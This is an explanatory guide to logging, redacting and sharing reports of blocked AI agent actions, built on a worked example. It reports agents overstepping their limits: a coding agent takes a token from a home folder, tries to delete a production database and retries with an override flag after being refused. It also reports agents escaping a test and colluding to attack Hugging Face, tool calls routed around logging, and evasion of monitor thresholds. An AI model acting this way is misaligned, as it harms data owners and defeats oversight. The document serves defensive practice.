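| Likely effect (estimate) | What if the call had run? | Payroll offline for 212 client firms; up to 4 h 42 min of changes lost, as last backup was at 12:00. Not checked: whether the token could delete backups. Source: J. Okafor, database engineer |

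All three kinds of cause appear here. The contextual factors were a vague request and a powerful token in an old file. The system factor was a harness that let the agent search an employee's home folder. The agent made an error of understanding when it mistook a live database for a leftover copy, and an error of decision when, after one refusal, it repeated the call with a flag meant to override checks.

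The note about Whitlock's preferences may have discouraged the agent from asking her sooner, which a reviewer could test by rerunning the task without the note. The harness update three days earlier may also have widened the agent's file access, which a reviewer could check in the change log. A reviewer who had only a one-line entry saying that rule DB-07 had refused a deletion would not have known to check either possibility.

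### Showing that nobody changed the file

People may have reasons to alter an evidence file. Whitlock, for example, might not want her manager to know that she had turned the prompts off. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any change gives a different one. The recorder calculates each entry's code from its content and the previous entry's code. The codes below are invented and shortened; a real one from SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 64 characters.

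| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent finds token | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent calls delete on payroll-prod-eu | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | DB-07 refuses | b940 | 2fd8 |
| 4 | Agent repeats call with --force | 2fd8 | e613 |

If someone changes "payroll-prod-eu" to "payroll-test" in entry 2, the altered text produces the code 51aa, but entry 3 still contains the original code, b940, so a checker can see that something is wrong. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every code from entry 2 onwards. Anyone with full control of the log can do that, so a copy of the last code, e613, has to be kept somewhere they can't change it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, acknowledges the same limit in a system for authorising agents' tool calls.

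The end of a log needs particular care. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000. The chain by itself detected the changes at nine positions but missed those at the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's code. Sealing the log in batches made those changes detectable too.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal use. Outside readers have more reason to doubt the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even an append-only log requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. The company can deposit the last hash in the chain with an auditor or a timestamping service that both sides accept. If the parties have not agreed on anyone, Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30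 per 100,000 entries. Few companies would need a blockchain just to share a lesson about tokens.

A valid chain shows that the entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them, but actions may still be missing, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. In tests with two agent products, Kodathala found that models performed sensitive actions through the products' built-in tools, bypassing the separate gateway that would have checked and logged them. The company therefore has to route every tool through the recorder and run the recorder on a machine that the agent has no credentials for.

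### Who can open the file, and for how long

Tarn Ledger's file contains a token, the names of two employees and the name of a customer. Only the people investigating the event or preparing the shared report need to read it, and the system should log each time they do. The token should be revoked first, because keeping a live credential in the evidence file gives someone another place to steal it from.

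Access can also be limited to part of a file. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry under its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys. This works only while the company controls the disclosure, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can derive the key to every entry in it.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Recent amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway, so six months is a benchmark for Tarn Ledger and probably not a legal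 duty.

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that six months may be too short, because an attacker can compromise an agent gradually and the company may notice only after the early logs are gone. They add that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A deployer could keep its logs for the full period and still have no record of the exact tool call.

Keeping everything for longer is at odds with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. A full trace can include payroll records that the agent happened to open, and storing thousands of such traces for years in case one matters later is hard to justify. Pustozerova and colleagues leave the right balance between retention and minimisation to future research.

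A reasonable compromise is to have two retention periods. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default time and extending it for events that need investigation. They report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under this kind of scheme, a company has to triage events before the default period ends. If it deletes traces after 30 days but reviews its blocks every quarter, it will lose most of the traces before anyone looks at them. When a reviewer selects a block, the company should immediately copy the trace into the evidence file, with a reason for keeping it and a date for reviewing that decision.

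A company can delete personal data later without breaking the hash chain. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted content of an entry but keeps the row and its code, so a checker can still verify the sequence. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the company must also destroy or replace the batch key, since anyone who has it can recreate the entry's key. They don't claim this satisfies EU privacy law, because the remaining metadata may still identify a person.

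Some traces never reach the developer's storage. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store no data by default, so customers with these agreements have to capture their own traces.

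## Removing personal data, secrets and identifying clues

The shared report cannot include the token or the names in Tarn Ledger's evidence file. Removing them is easier than finding every other identifying detail. A reader with a language model and a search engine can often work out who a text is about from details that nobody thought to remove.

### Where private material sits in a trace

Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, a guide to publishing traces on a site that hosts AI models and datasets, warns that a trace may expose user prompts, tool inputs and outputs, screenshots, file paths, credentials, unpublished code and personal details. The guide also suggests asking the agent to upload the trace, which is a poor idea when the trace shows that agent overstepping its authority.

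Command output needs the most attention in coding traces. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 real sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands. A single command that lists a computer's settings can print every credential stored there.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 downloadable add-ons for agents and found credential leaks in 520. Of the 1,371 problems it classed as vulnerabilities, 73.5% came from debugging statements that print values to the screen. In an ordinary program only the developer sees that output, but an agent's harness passes it to the model. The model may then repeat the credential in its reasoning text or next tool call, so a single secret can appear in several parts of the trace.

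Error messages are nearly as bad, because a failed database connection often reveals the server's hostname and the account name, and sometimes the password. File paths tend to include a user name, as /home/dwhitlock/old/restore.env does at Tarn Ledger. If the agent read an inbox or a chat channel, the trace also contains messages from people who never used the agent and don't know the trace exists. These people are easy to forget. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes a large collection of code and developers' discussions, masked the user names of people taking part in a conversation but left mentions of anyone else in place.

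Secrets, direct identifiers and indirect clues need different treatment. A secret, such as a token or private key, gives access to something and is dangerous even if no reader knows whose it is. A direct identifier, such as a name or email address, points to one person or company. An indirect clue, such as an exact time or a rare piece of software, only narrows the possibilities, but a few clues together can identify the person or company. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a well-known estimate that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Similarly, a record that mentions a payroll software vendor with exactly 212 client firms may fit only one company.

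### Revoking credentials and choosing fields

The company should revoke every exposed credential before it edits anything, because editing one text doesn't remove the credential from other copies. Chen and colleagues found that after developers had removed keys from 107 code repositories, the keys survived in more than 50 independent copies. Someone should also check whether anyone used the credentials before the company revoked them.

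Next, a company can either scrub the whole trace or start with an empty record and add only selected fields. opentraces, a tool for sharing coding sessions, scrubs the whole trace. It scans every field for secrets and personal data, replaces what it finds and lets the user review the result, with a warning that "no redaction is perfect". This suits people who want whole sessions to improve coding agents. Sharing a safety lesson requires much less data, so it is better to use an allow-list, a short list of fields that may leave the company, and omit everything else by default.

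An allow-list reduces the risk of a leak because the redaction tools have fewer sensitive items to catch. Suppose a full trace contains 50 sensitive items, and the tools catch each one independently with probability 0.99. They would catch all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about two reports in five would leak something. If the allowed fields contain only five sensitive items, the same tools would produce a clean report about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). To match that on the full trace, they would have to catch each item with a probability of about 0.999.

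Misses tend to cluster, because a tool that doesn't recognise one token format will miss every token in that format. More reports therefore come out clean than a calculation assuming independent misses would predict, but the reports that do contain leaks contain more of them.

A middle option is to have a language model rewrite the trace. *RedAct* (2026) does this to stop rivals from copying an agent's skills. The model replaces formulas, parameters and code details with general descriptions, but keeps the order of steps, the evidence of tool use and the final answers. The system rejects a rewrite that loses the parts needed to check the result. A reviewer of an incident report could similarly reject any version that no longer shows what the agent tried and what stopped it.

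### Finding what is left

Even a short form needs checking, because people paste sensitive data into it. Pattern matching is the simplest method and works well for credentials with a fixed prefix. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, documents the types of data its pattern-based scanner misses, including private keys in the common PEM format, bearer tokens, passwords, database connection strings and personal data in general. NovaFabric scans the redacted output again, which helps confirm that the replacements worked, but a second scan with the same patterns misses the same types of data.

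Entropy checks flag strings that seem random. If character *i* makes up a share pᵢ of a string, the string's entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per character. A random 40-character key made of letters and digits typically scores between 4.5 and 5. Tarn Ledger's token, tl-9f27-restore, scores 3.37, and the database name payroll-prod-eu scores 3.24. A threshold low enough to catch the token would also flag many ordinary names.

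Named-entity models find names, places, dates and organisations in running text. Microsoft's free tool Presidio is a common choice. A language model can also notice that a phrase such as "the only payroll provider on the island" identifies a company without naming it. Sending an unredacted trace to an outside model provider discloses its contents, so the company doing the redaction should run the model on its own machines where it can.

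The company also has to decide what happens when a detector crashes. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, stores the event unredacted because its designers would rather risk storing a secret than lose an entry. That choice is defensible for an internal log, but a shared report needs the opposite rule, under which the company releases nothing until every check has finished.

### Pseudonyms and hashes

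Replacements should be consistent within a report, so that "User A" and "token 1" always mean the same person and the same token. The list that matches pseudonyms to real names stays in the evidence file. Each report should use new pseudonyms, because reused ones could let a reader link several reports about one person and combine the clues.

Some tools use hashes as pseudonyms, and opentraces can replace parts of a file path with them. Hashes can't be reversed, but a plain hash protects only values that nobody could guess. If a report contains the plain hash of "dwhitlock", a reader can collect likely user names from a networking site, hash each one and look for a match. Hashing ten thousand names takes less than a second on a laptop, and hashing all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers takes under a minute on a modern graphics card.

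A keyed hash, for which HMAC is the standard method, mixes a long random secret key into the calculation. Readers without the key cannot test guesses, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. The company can still recompute the codes, so the key needs the same protection as a list of names. If the company uses one key for all its reports, the same person gets the same code in each, and readers can again link that person across reports. For a single report, a label such as "User A" is simpler and reveals less.

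The hash chain in the evidence file carries the same risk. If the shared report included an entry's hash and removed only the database's name from the entry, a reader who knew the log's format and the previous hash could try names until one produced the same hash.

### Generalising, and the limits of k-anonymity

Details that could indirectly identify those involved need to be less precise. For example, an exact time becomes a quarter of the year, "212 clients" becomes "more than 100 clients", and "payroll software" becomes "business software". Time intervals can usually stay exact, because "twelve seconds later" shows how quickly the agent retried without revealing the date.

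The usual measure of how well this works is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in its identifying columns appears in at least k rows. If five reports in a database share the entries "finance, 50 to 249 staff, third quarter of 2026" and every other combination appears at least five times, then k is 5, and a reader using only those columns cannot narrow a report down to fewer than five rows. The rows may still reveal too much. If all five companies had turned off their approval prompts, a reader who knows that a company is among the five learns that it did so.

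A useful k is hard to reach in a small database. With 20 sectors, 5 size bands and 12 months, there are 1,200 combinations, so a collection the size of the Agent Incident Registry (487 records) would average 0.4 records per combination. Reducing these to 5 sectors, 3 size bands and 4 quarters would leave 60 combinations and raise the average to about eight records, though the rarer combinations would still contain only one or two.

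K-anonymity does not work on free text, because free text has no fixed set of identifying columns. Any phrase may be a clue, and the reader chooses which clues to follow. Two accounts of different incidents are almost never identical, so almost every account is in a group of one. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough to contain many reports. They also warn that this can hide real differences between incidents, and that someone could submit crafted reports to isolate a competitor's record in the published totals.

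Banning narrative in records of blocked actions would lose too much, because the sequence of steps is usually the useful part. A short account built from generalised fields is a reasonable compromise, but no formula guarantees that it is anonymous, so somebody has to test it.

### How often language models identify people from redacted text

The best-known test used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication and had a model with web search look for matching work. The model found the specific publication in six cases. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less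 than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li kept the model from refusing by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may answer the complaint about consent, but the redaction still failed to hide the identities of people who could reasonably have expected it to.

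Lermen and colleagues attacked the same collection and judged that they had identified 9 of 33 scientists, with two wrong answers. They also tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and their agent then named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per profile. They point out that these users had not tried to hide, so truly anonymous users would be harder to identify.

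Nobody has a list of the true identities behind Anthropic's interviews, so counts of re-identified interviews are uncertain. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches among the 1,250 interviews. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 interviews they could link to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Either way, the share is around 4%, which is low for the whole collection but doesn't help the people affected.

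Wen and Li then built a test with known answers. They had a model write invented interviews based on public facts about 822 people who had given their names in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. After removing direct identifiers, they gave the transcripts to 15 configurations of language models and blocked search results from the original Reddit forum. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of transcripts. Three models that anyone can download and run named the right person in 15% to 28% of transcripts without web search, using what they had learned in training. For six of the configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the guesses they marked as high-confidence were right.

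The tests of defences used 143 of these transcripts, each of which at least one model had already identified. With no further protection, twelve attacking configurations were right 75.1% of the time on average. Masking named entities with Presidio reduced this only to 62.0%. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time span, and Presidio changed just 0.42% of the characters. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 45.9%.

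Wen and Li report that at least one of the twelve attackers still succeeded on 85.3% of the masked transcripts, and they give the same figure for the strongest attacker, Kimi K3, alone. Either the other eleven succeeded on no transcript where Kimi K3 failed, or the combined figure should be higher.

A more targeted method worked better. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to mark the passages that revealed people's identities. Deleting those passages cut average accuracy to 35.1%, but the small model found only 52% of the text that a larger model had marked as risky, far below the 99% in the calculation above. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut accuracy to 34.2%, but several attackers dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Incident reports cannot use false details because readers will act on them.

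Li and colleagues compared methods on their 53 real interviews and measured how much useful information each method kept. The ranges below cover three attacking models.

| Method | Still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
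| Earlier tool that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, searching for clues specific to each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

Their own system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details from it, and the changed passages show where the risk was. AURA then generates several replacements for those passages only and chooses the safest. Versions using downloadable models did about as well as the version using an outside provider, so a company could use this method without sending its traces elsewhere.

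The main comparison doesn't include unedited transcripts, so some of the apparent protection may come from attacks that would have failed on a second try even without editing, but the ranking is still informative. The detailed instructions asked the model to preserve useful content as well as hide identities, and the model preserved enough to identify up to 33 people. A company that asks a chatbot to "anonymise this report" will probably have a similar problem.

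All of these experiments used interviews or forum posts. An incident report may be harder to trace, because a payroll engineer usually has a thinner public record than a scientist with publications. But companies name the software they use in job postings and describe their outages on status pages, which could make a report easier to trace. The figures show which methods are weak, but they don't measure how often those methods would fail on incident reports.

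### Testing the report before it leaves

Someone who did not write the report should try to identify the company and the people in it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office recommends this kind of check in its guidance on anonymisation (2025), which describes a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent and can use the internet and public records but starts with no inside knowledge. Today, the person doing the check should also have a language model with web search.

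Testing with one model is not enough, since Li and colleagues' three attackers identified between 26 and 40 people from the same Presidio output. A model's refusal to name anyone doesn't show that a record is safe either. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches had found the right person for 62% of the transcripts. The tester should therefore read the search log as well as the answer.

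A wrong guess can also do harm. When Wen and Li's attackers found the right person in the search results but chose a different answer, 81.6% of those answers named a specific innocent person. If the tester's model confidently attributes Tarn Ledger's near miss to a competitor, the report needs more work, even though Tarn Ledger is well hidden.

A record that passes the test once can still become identifiable later. Li notes that more of the interviewed scientists may become identifiable as their unpublished papers appear. A company could similarly identify itself by describing the same event at a conference a year later, when it can no longer withdraw the report.

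### The Flock logs

Redaction can also fail because too many people are responsible for it. Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to American police departments, and its audit logs record searches by departments around the country, so one department's redaction mistake could expose investigations elsewhere. In January 2026, 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* described how a handful of departments had released these logs in response to public records requests without removing the plates. A website, HaveIBeenFlocked.com, collected the files and made more than 2.3 million plates searchable. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Flock AI Surveillance Data Leak Exposes Millions, Triggers Privacy Backlash* adds that Santa Cruz ended its contract with Flock.

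Flock threatened the website's creator and changed the logs. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* quotes a company email announcing that the network logs would no longer include officers' names, plates, vehicle descriptions or the free-text reason for a search. Have I Been Flocked's *Florence, KY Oct 2025–Jan 2026* shows the effect on one city's released logs, which contained 66,642 different plates in week 47 of 2025 but only four in week 51, after the change. The week 51 logs still recorded 175,531 searches.

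Removing the columns at the source worked far better than relying on thousands of departments to redact by hand. But it also removed the stated reason for each search, which outsiders needed to judge whether police were using the cameras properly. Flock could have replaced the plates with pseudonyms and the reasons with broad categories, which would have protected drivers and kept some of the logs' value for oversight.

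If members of an incident-report exchange sent one another detailed records and left redaction until publication, everyone's privacy would depend on the least careful member. Senders should also not assume that the recipient will redact the text. The *Privacy Policy* of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, covers the site's visitors and submitters but does not describe any step for removing other people's details from a report. It does allow submissions under "Anonymous", an option worth using because an engineer's name on the site's public leaderboard could reveal their employer.

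### When a redacted record is still personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people, so it doesn't cover Tarn Ledger's trade secrets. It does cover the fact that Dana Whitlock turned off her approval prompts, and calling her "User A" doesn't necessarily change that. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, which means that nobody can link the data to a person without extra information that the organisation keeps separately.

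In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered whose ability to link data to a person matters. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told those people that Deloitte might receive their data.

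The Court held that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. They remain personal for an organisation that can reverse the pseudonyms. For a recipient, they are personal only if it has means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. When an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive the data. This duty applies if that organisation can identify them, even if the recipient cannot. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but those rules define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

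For Tarn Ledger, the shared report therefore remains personal data as long as the company keeps the evidence file. The company needs a legal basis for sharing it, and its privacy notice for staff should mention that incident reports may go to outsiders. For a recipient with no access to the file and no realistic way to identify Whitlock, the report may be anonymous data. Publication makes it harder to argue that the report is anonymous, because the readers will include people who know her. The legal test also covers cost, time and available technology, and an attack that costs $0.50 and takes four minutes is hard to call unrealistic.

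Regulators have been stricter than the Court. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, issued draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. The guidelines treat pseudonymised data as personal if anyone could reasonably combine it with the extra information needed to identify people, even when different organisations hold the data and that information. The draft predates the Court's ruling, so the ruling takes priority where they conflict. The draft's practical advice is still useful, particularly that an organisation should decide in advance who must be unable to link the data to individuals.

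### Tarn Ledger's report after redaction

This is the worked example from the evidence file after redaction. T stands for the time of the blocked call.

| Field | Shared version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | Third quarter of 2026 | Exact time and run number removed |
| Requester and identity | User A, an employee; agent used User A's account; no subagents | Name and email replaced |
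| Request | Clean up the test environment before a customer demo | Customer's name and weekday removed |
| System | Coding agent 3.2; harness update a few days earlier | Exact date removed |
| Autonomy | Intended: ask before every deletion. Effective: User A had turned prompts off about two weeks earlier | Name and date replaced |
| Tools | Available: shell, file search, browser, database client. Used: all except browser | Nothing |
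| Memory | Read a note from the day the prompts went off: user prefers no questions during clean-ups. No writes | Name and date removed |
| Trust boundary | User A only; reviewer found no instructions in the files the agent read | Name replaced |
| Lead-up | Test token had expired; agent searched for another and found token 1 in an old settings file in User A's home folder | File path replaced |
| Credential | Token 1 gave full control of every database; company revoked it within an hour | Exact time removed |
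| Exact call | Delete [production database] using token 1 | Command, database name and token replaced |
| Safeguard | Harness rule against deleting production databases | Internal rule number and version removed |
| Message returned | "Cannot delete a production database." | Rule number removed |
| Next actions | T + 12 seconds: same call with an override flag, which the rule also stopped. T + 43 seconds: asked User A | Clock times changed to intervals |
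| Agent's explanation (claim) | The database looked like an unused copy from an earlier demo. False: tens of thousands of queries in the previous hour | Database name and exact count removed |
| Likely effect (estimate) | Service offline for more than 100 client firms; several hours of changes lost. Not checked: whether the token could delete backups. Source: a database engineer | Sector, exact figures and engineer's name removed |

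A search for names and passwords would have missed several of these clues. The database name, payroll-prod-eu, reveals the company's business and region. The token begins with "tl", the company's initials, so masking only its last characters would have left the initials visible. If the dbctl command belonged to a tool that few companies use, a reader could identify Tarn Ledger from a job advert that mentioned the tool. The report keeps the agent's version number because other users of that version need it, although how much to disclose about the system and its safeguards is a separate decision.

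Another company could still learn a lot from this version. It could search old settings files for tokens with full control, stop its agents from reading employees' home folders, and look for memory notes that discourage questions. It could also test whether its agents repeat a refused command with an override flag. It could not check the damage estimate, because the evidence is in Tarn Ledger's file.

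Some of Whitlock's colleagues will still recognize her in the redacted report because they will remember the demo and know who was preparing for it. The most awkward detail for her is that she turned the prompts off. The report could say "a user setting had disabled the prompts", which keeps the lesson and puts less emphasis on her choice. Tarn Ledger should also show her the report before sending it, since she is more likely than any software to notice which details point to her.

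## Deciding how much operational detail to release

Tarn Ledger's redacted report names nobody, but a careful reader can still learn a lot about the company's defences. The report reveals that the company's agents can read employees' home folders, that one old token opened every database, and that nobody checked whether that token could delete the backups. This is operational detail, which means information about systems, safeguards or methods that could help someone attack or evade them. Tarn Ledger can't cut all of it, because other companies need some of it to test their own agents.

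### Sorting details by who gains

For each detail, the company has to ask how defenders elsewhere could use it and what it would let attackers do that they couldn't do before.

Detection thresholds are an easy case because releasing them helps attackers much more than it helps other companies. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when an agent deletes more than 50 files in a minute. Another company would have to choose its own threshold anyway, because its agents and workloads are different. An attacker who knows the threshold can delete 49 files a minute and remove 10,000 files in less than three and a half hours without triggering the alert. Releasing internal hostnames and network layouts also helps attackers much more than other companies.

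Releasing the pattern of a failure usually helps people who run agents more than it helps attackers. If an agent's token expires and the agent starts searching old files for another, other operators can check their own agents for the same behavior. An attacker gains little from knowing this, because no attacker was involved in the failure.

The hard cases are details that both defenders and criminals could use to reproduce an attack, such as an unpatched flaw in widely used software or the exact planted text that tricked an agent. The table sorts details using five questions, asked in order, and the first "yes" determines how a detail is handled.

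| Question, in this order | Decision if yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it useless to outside defenders? | Withhold | Internal hostnames |
| Would an attacker gain little from it? | Release | Agent looked for another token after its own expired |
| Would a less exact version teach the same lesson? | Generalise | "A limit on deletions per minute", without the number |
| Is somebody preparing a fix? | Delay until fixed, and tell only the people fixing it | Flaw in a package server that many companies run |
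| Can particular people use it now, with no fix in sight? | Restrict to named recipients | Planted text that still tricks several agents |

Someone should then read the report as a whole, since details that look harmless separately can together reveal a way into the system. The company should record in the evidence file why it withheld each item and mark each omission in the shared report, so that a reader who sees "threshold withheld" knows a threshold exists and can ask about it.

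A company should not count embarrassment or trade secrets as security reasons for withholding operational detail. It may have a fair reason to protect trade secrets, but it should label anything it removes for commercial reasons as a commercial redaction.

### Marking who may read a report

A company that restricts a detail has to tell recipients who they may share it with. Security teams commonly do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender puts one of five labels on a document or message.

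| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol works among people who expect to need one another's reports again. It doesn't encrypt reports or contractually bind the people who receive them. A single sentence marked RED can also keep the rest of a report from people who could use it, so writing two documents is easier than writing one with mixed labels.

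The sender should also say whether recipients may give the report to an outside company's AI model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when the company tried this with the logs of an intrusion, the commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used a downloadable model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Recipients of a detailed technical report may run into the same refusals.

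### Three versions of the Tarn Ledger report

Suppose Tarn Ledger's engineers find a gap in rule DB-07. The rule recognises only the dbctl command, so an agent could still delete the same database through its database client. The company could write the report at three levels of detail.

| Detail | Summary | Pattern | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Agent tried to delete a production database during a clean-up | Same, after its test token expired | Exact command and options |
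| Credential | Left out | Full-control token in an old settings file in the user's home folder | File name and the agent's search commands |
| Autonomy | Left out | Approval prompts off; memory note discouraged questions | Settings and full text of the note |
| Safeguard | A rule | Rule against deleting production databases | Text of DB-07, including the gap |
| After the block | Left out | Same call with an override flag 12 seconds later, then asked the user | Full trace from step 38 |
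| System | A coding agent | A coding agent with shell and database access | Version 3.2 and the recent harness update |
| Label | TLP:CLEAR | TLP:CLEAR | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |

Another company could use the summary only to confirm that it has a rule about production databases. It could not build a test, because it would not know what led the agent to the database.

The pattern version has enough detail to build a test. An engineer sets up a throwaway database, labels it as production and puts a fake full-control token in an old settings file. The agent gets an expired token and a request to clean up the test environment, and it runs without approval prompts. The engineer then checks whether the agent searches for another token, tries the deletion, or repeats a refused call with an override flag. One run would be weak evidence, but if an agent repeats refused calls in 10% of runs, 20 runs have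 about an 88% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

The technical version adds what the agent's developer needs to reproduce the event on the same product. Tarn Ledger should send it to that developer without the text of DB-07, an internal company rule that the developer has no use for. The description of the gap in that rule stays in the evidence file until Tarn Ledger has closed the gap. It is then worth adding to the public version that the company's rule covered one route to the database and missed another.

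The redacted report's line "Not checked: whether the token could delete backups" points an attacker at a possible weakness, so the company should check this before publishing and include the answer. It should also withhold the version number until the developer has checked whether the harness update widened the agent's access to files. The number adds little if the update didn't, but if it did, everyone on version 3.2 needs to know, preferably along with the fix.

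### What four organisations published in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The organisations that wrote about this incident had to decide how much detail to release, just as they would for a blocked action.

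Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The account named the two kinds of flaw that had let the intruder in, which the company had already fixed, but described the affected material only as "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. On 27 July the company published a much longer timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and compared them with its own platform's logs. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the timeline "extremely detailed". It was specific enough for Elastic, which sells security software, to match each stage of the intrusion to a detection rule. Elastic was advertising rules it already had, but its customers could see which ones to switch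 on.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved in the Hugging Face hack, and posted updates during its investigation. On 26 August it published a technical report, which is 37 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report gives a dated timeline, the kinds of flaw involved and the extent of the damage, including 41 Hugging Face worker machines on which agents ran code. It doesn't name the research model that did most of this, and it refers to one affected platform only as "Organization 1". OpenAI had already told JFrog about the flaws in Artifactory, the JFrog package server its agents misused, and had helped validate the patches.

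The independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day and describes six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

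The three investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI attested that these were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign otherwise. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, apart from a high-level account of the terms. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to thirty "for IP reasons". The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. On the first page, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. A statement like this would be useful in any redacted report because it comes from someone who has seen both versions.

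OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic named its testing partner, Irregular, and two of the three models, but none of the organisations. It promised to release one "lightly redacted" transcript within a week and held back the others to protect the organisations.

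| Publisher | Main details withheld | Outsiders with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (first disclosure) | Contents of the affected datasets | Forensic specialists |
| OpenAI | Name of the research model; identity of Organization 1 | CrowdStrike, a security firm; METR and Redwood for agents' behaviour |
| Wijk and colleagues | Most raw reasoning; some quantities; how OpenAI trained the model | The three investigators |
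| Anthropic | Names of three organisations; all transcripts but one | Irregular; METR review under discussion |

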